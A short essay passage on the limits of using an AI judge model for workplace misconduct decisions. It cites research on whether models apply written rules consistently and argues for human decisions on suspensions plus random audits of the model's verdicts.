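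The reply is convincing if outsiders can test the whole system and not just read its instructions. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) notes that models don't always follow their written rules, and studies whether they judge a rule the same way on its own as they do within a larger set. If they don't, adding a clause about passwords could change verdicts about payroll files in a way nobody could detect by reading the rules.

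A model's mistakes also affect more cases than a single reviewer's. In a team of 20 with equal workloads, a prejudiced reviewer decides only 5% of the cases, but a prejudiced model that replaces the team decides every case. If the same model is used for appeals, it will probably repeat its mistakes, which is a good reason for the EU's rule against fully automated complaint decisions. A company could reasonably let a model decide on small, reversible responses and have people decide on suspensions and police reports. Those people should also check a random sample of the model's decisions, including the cases it dismissed.
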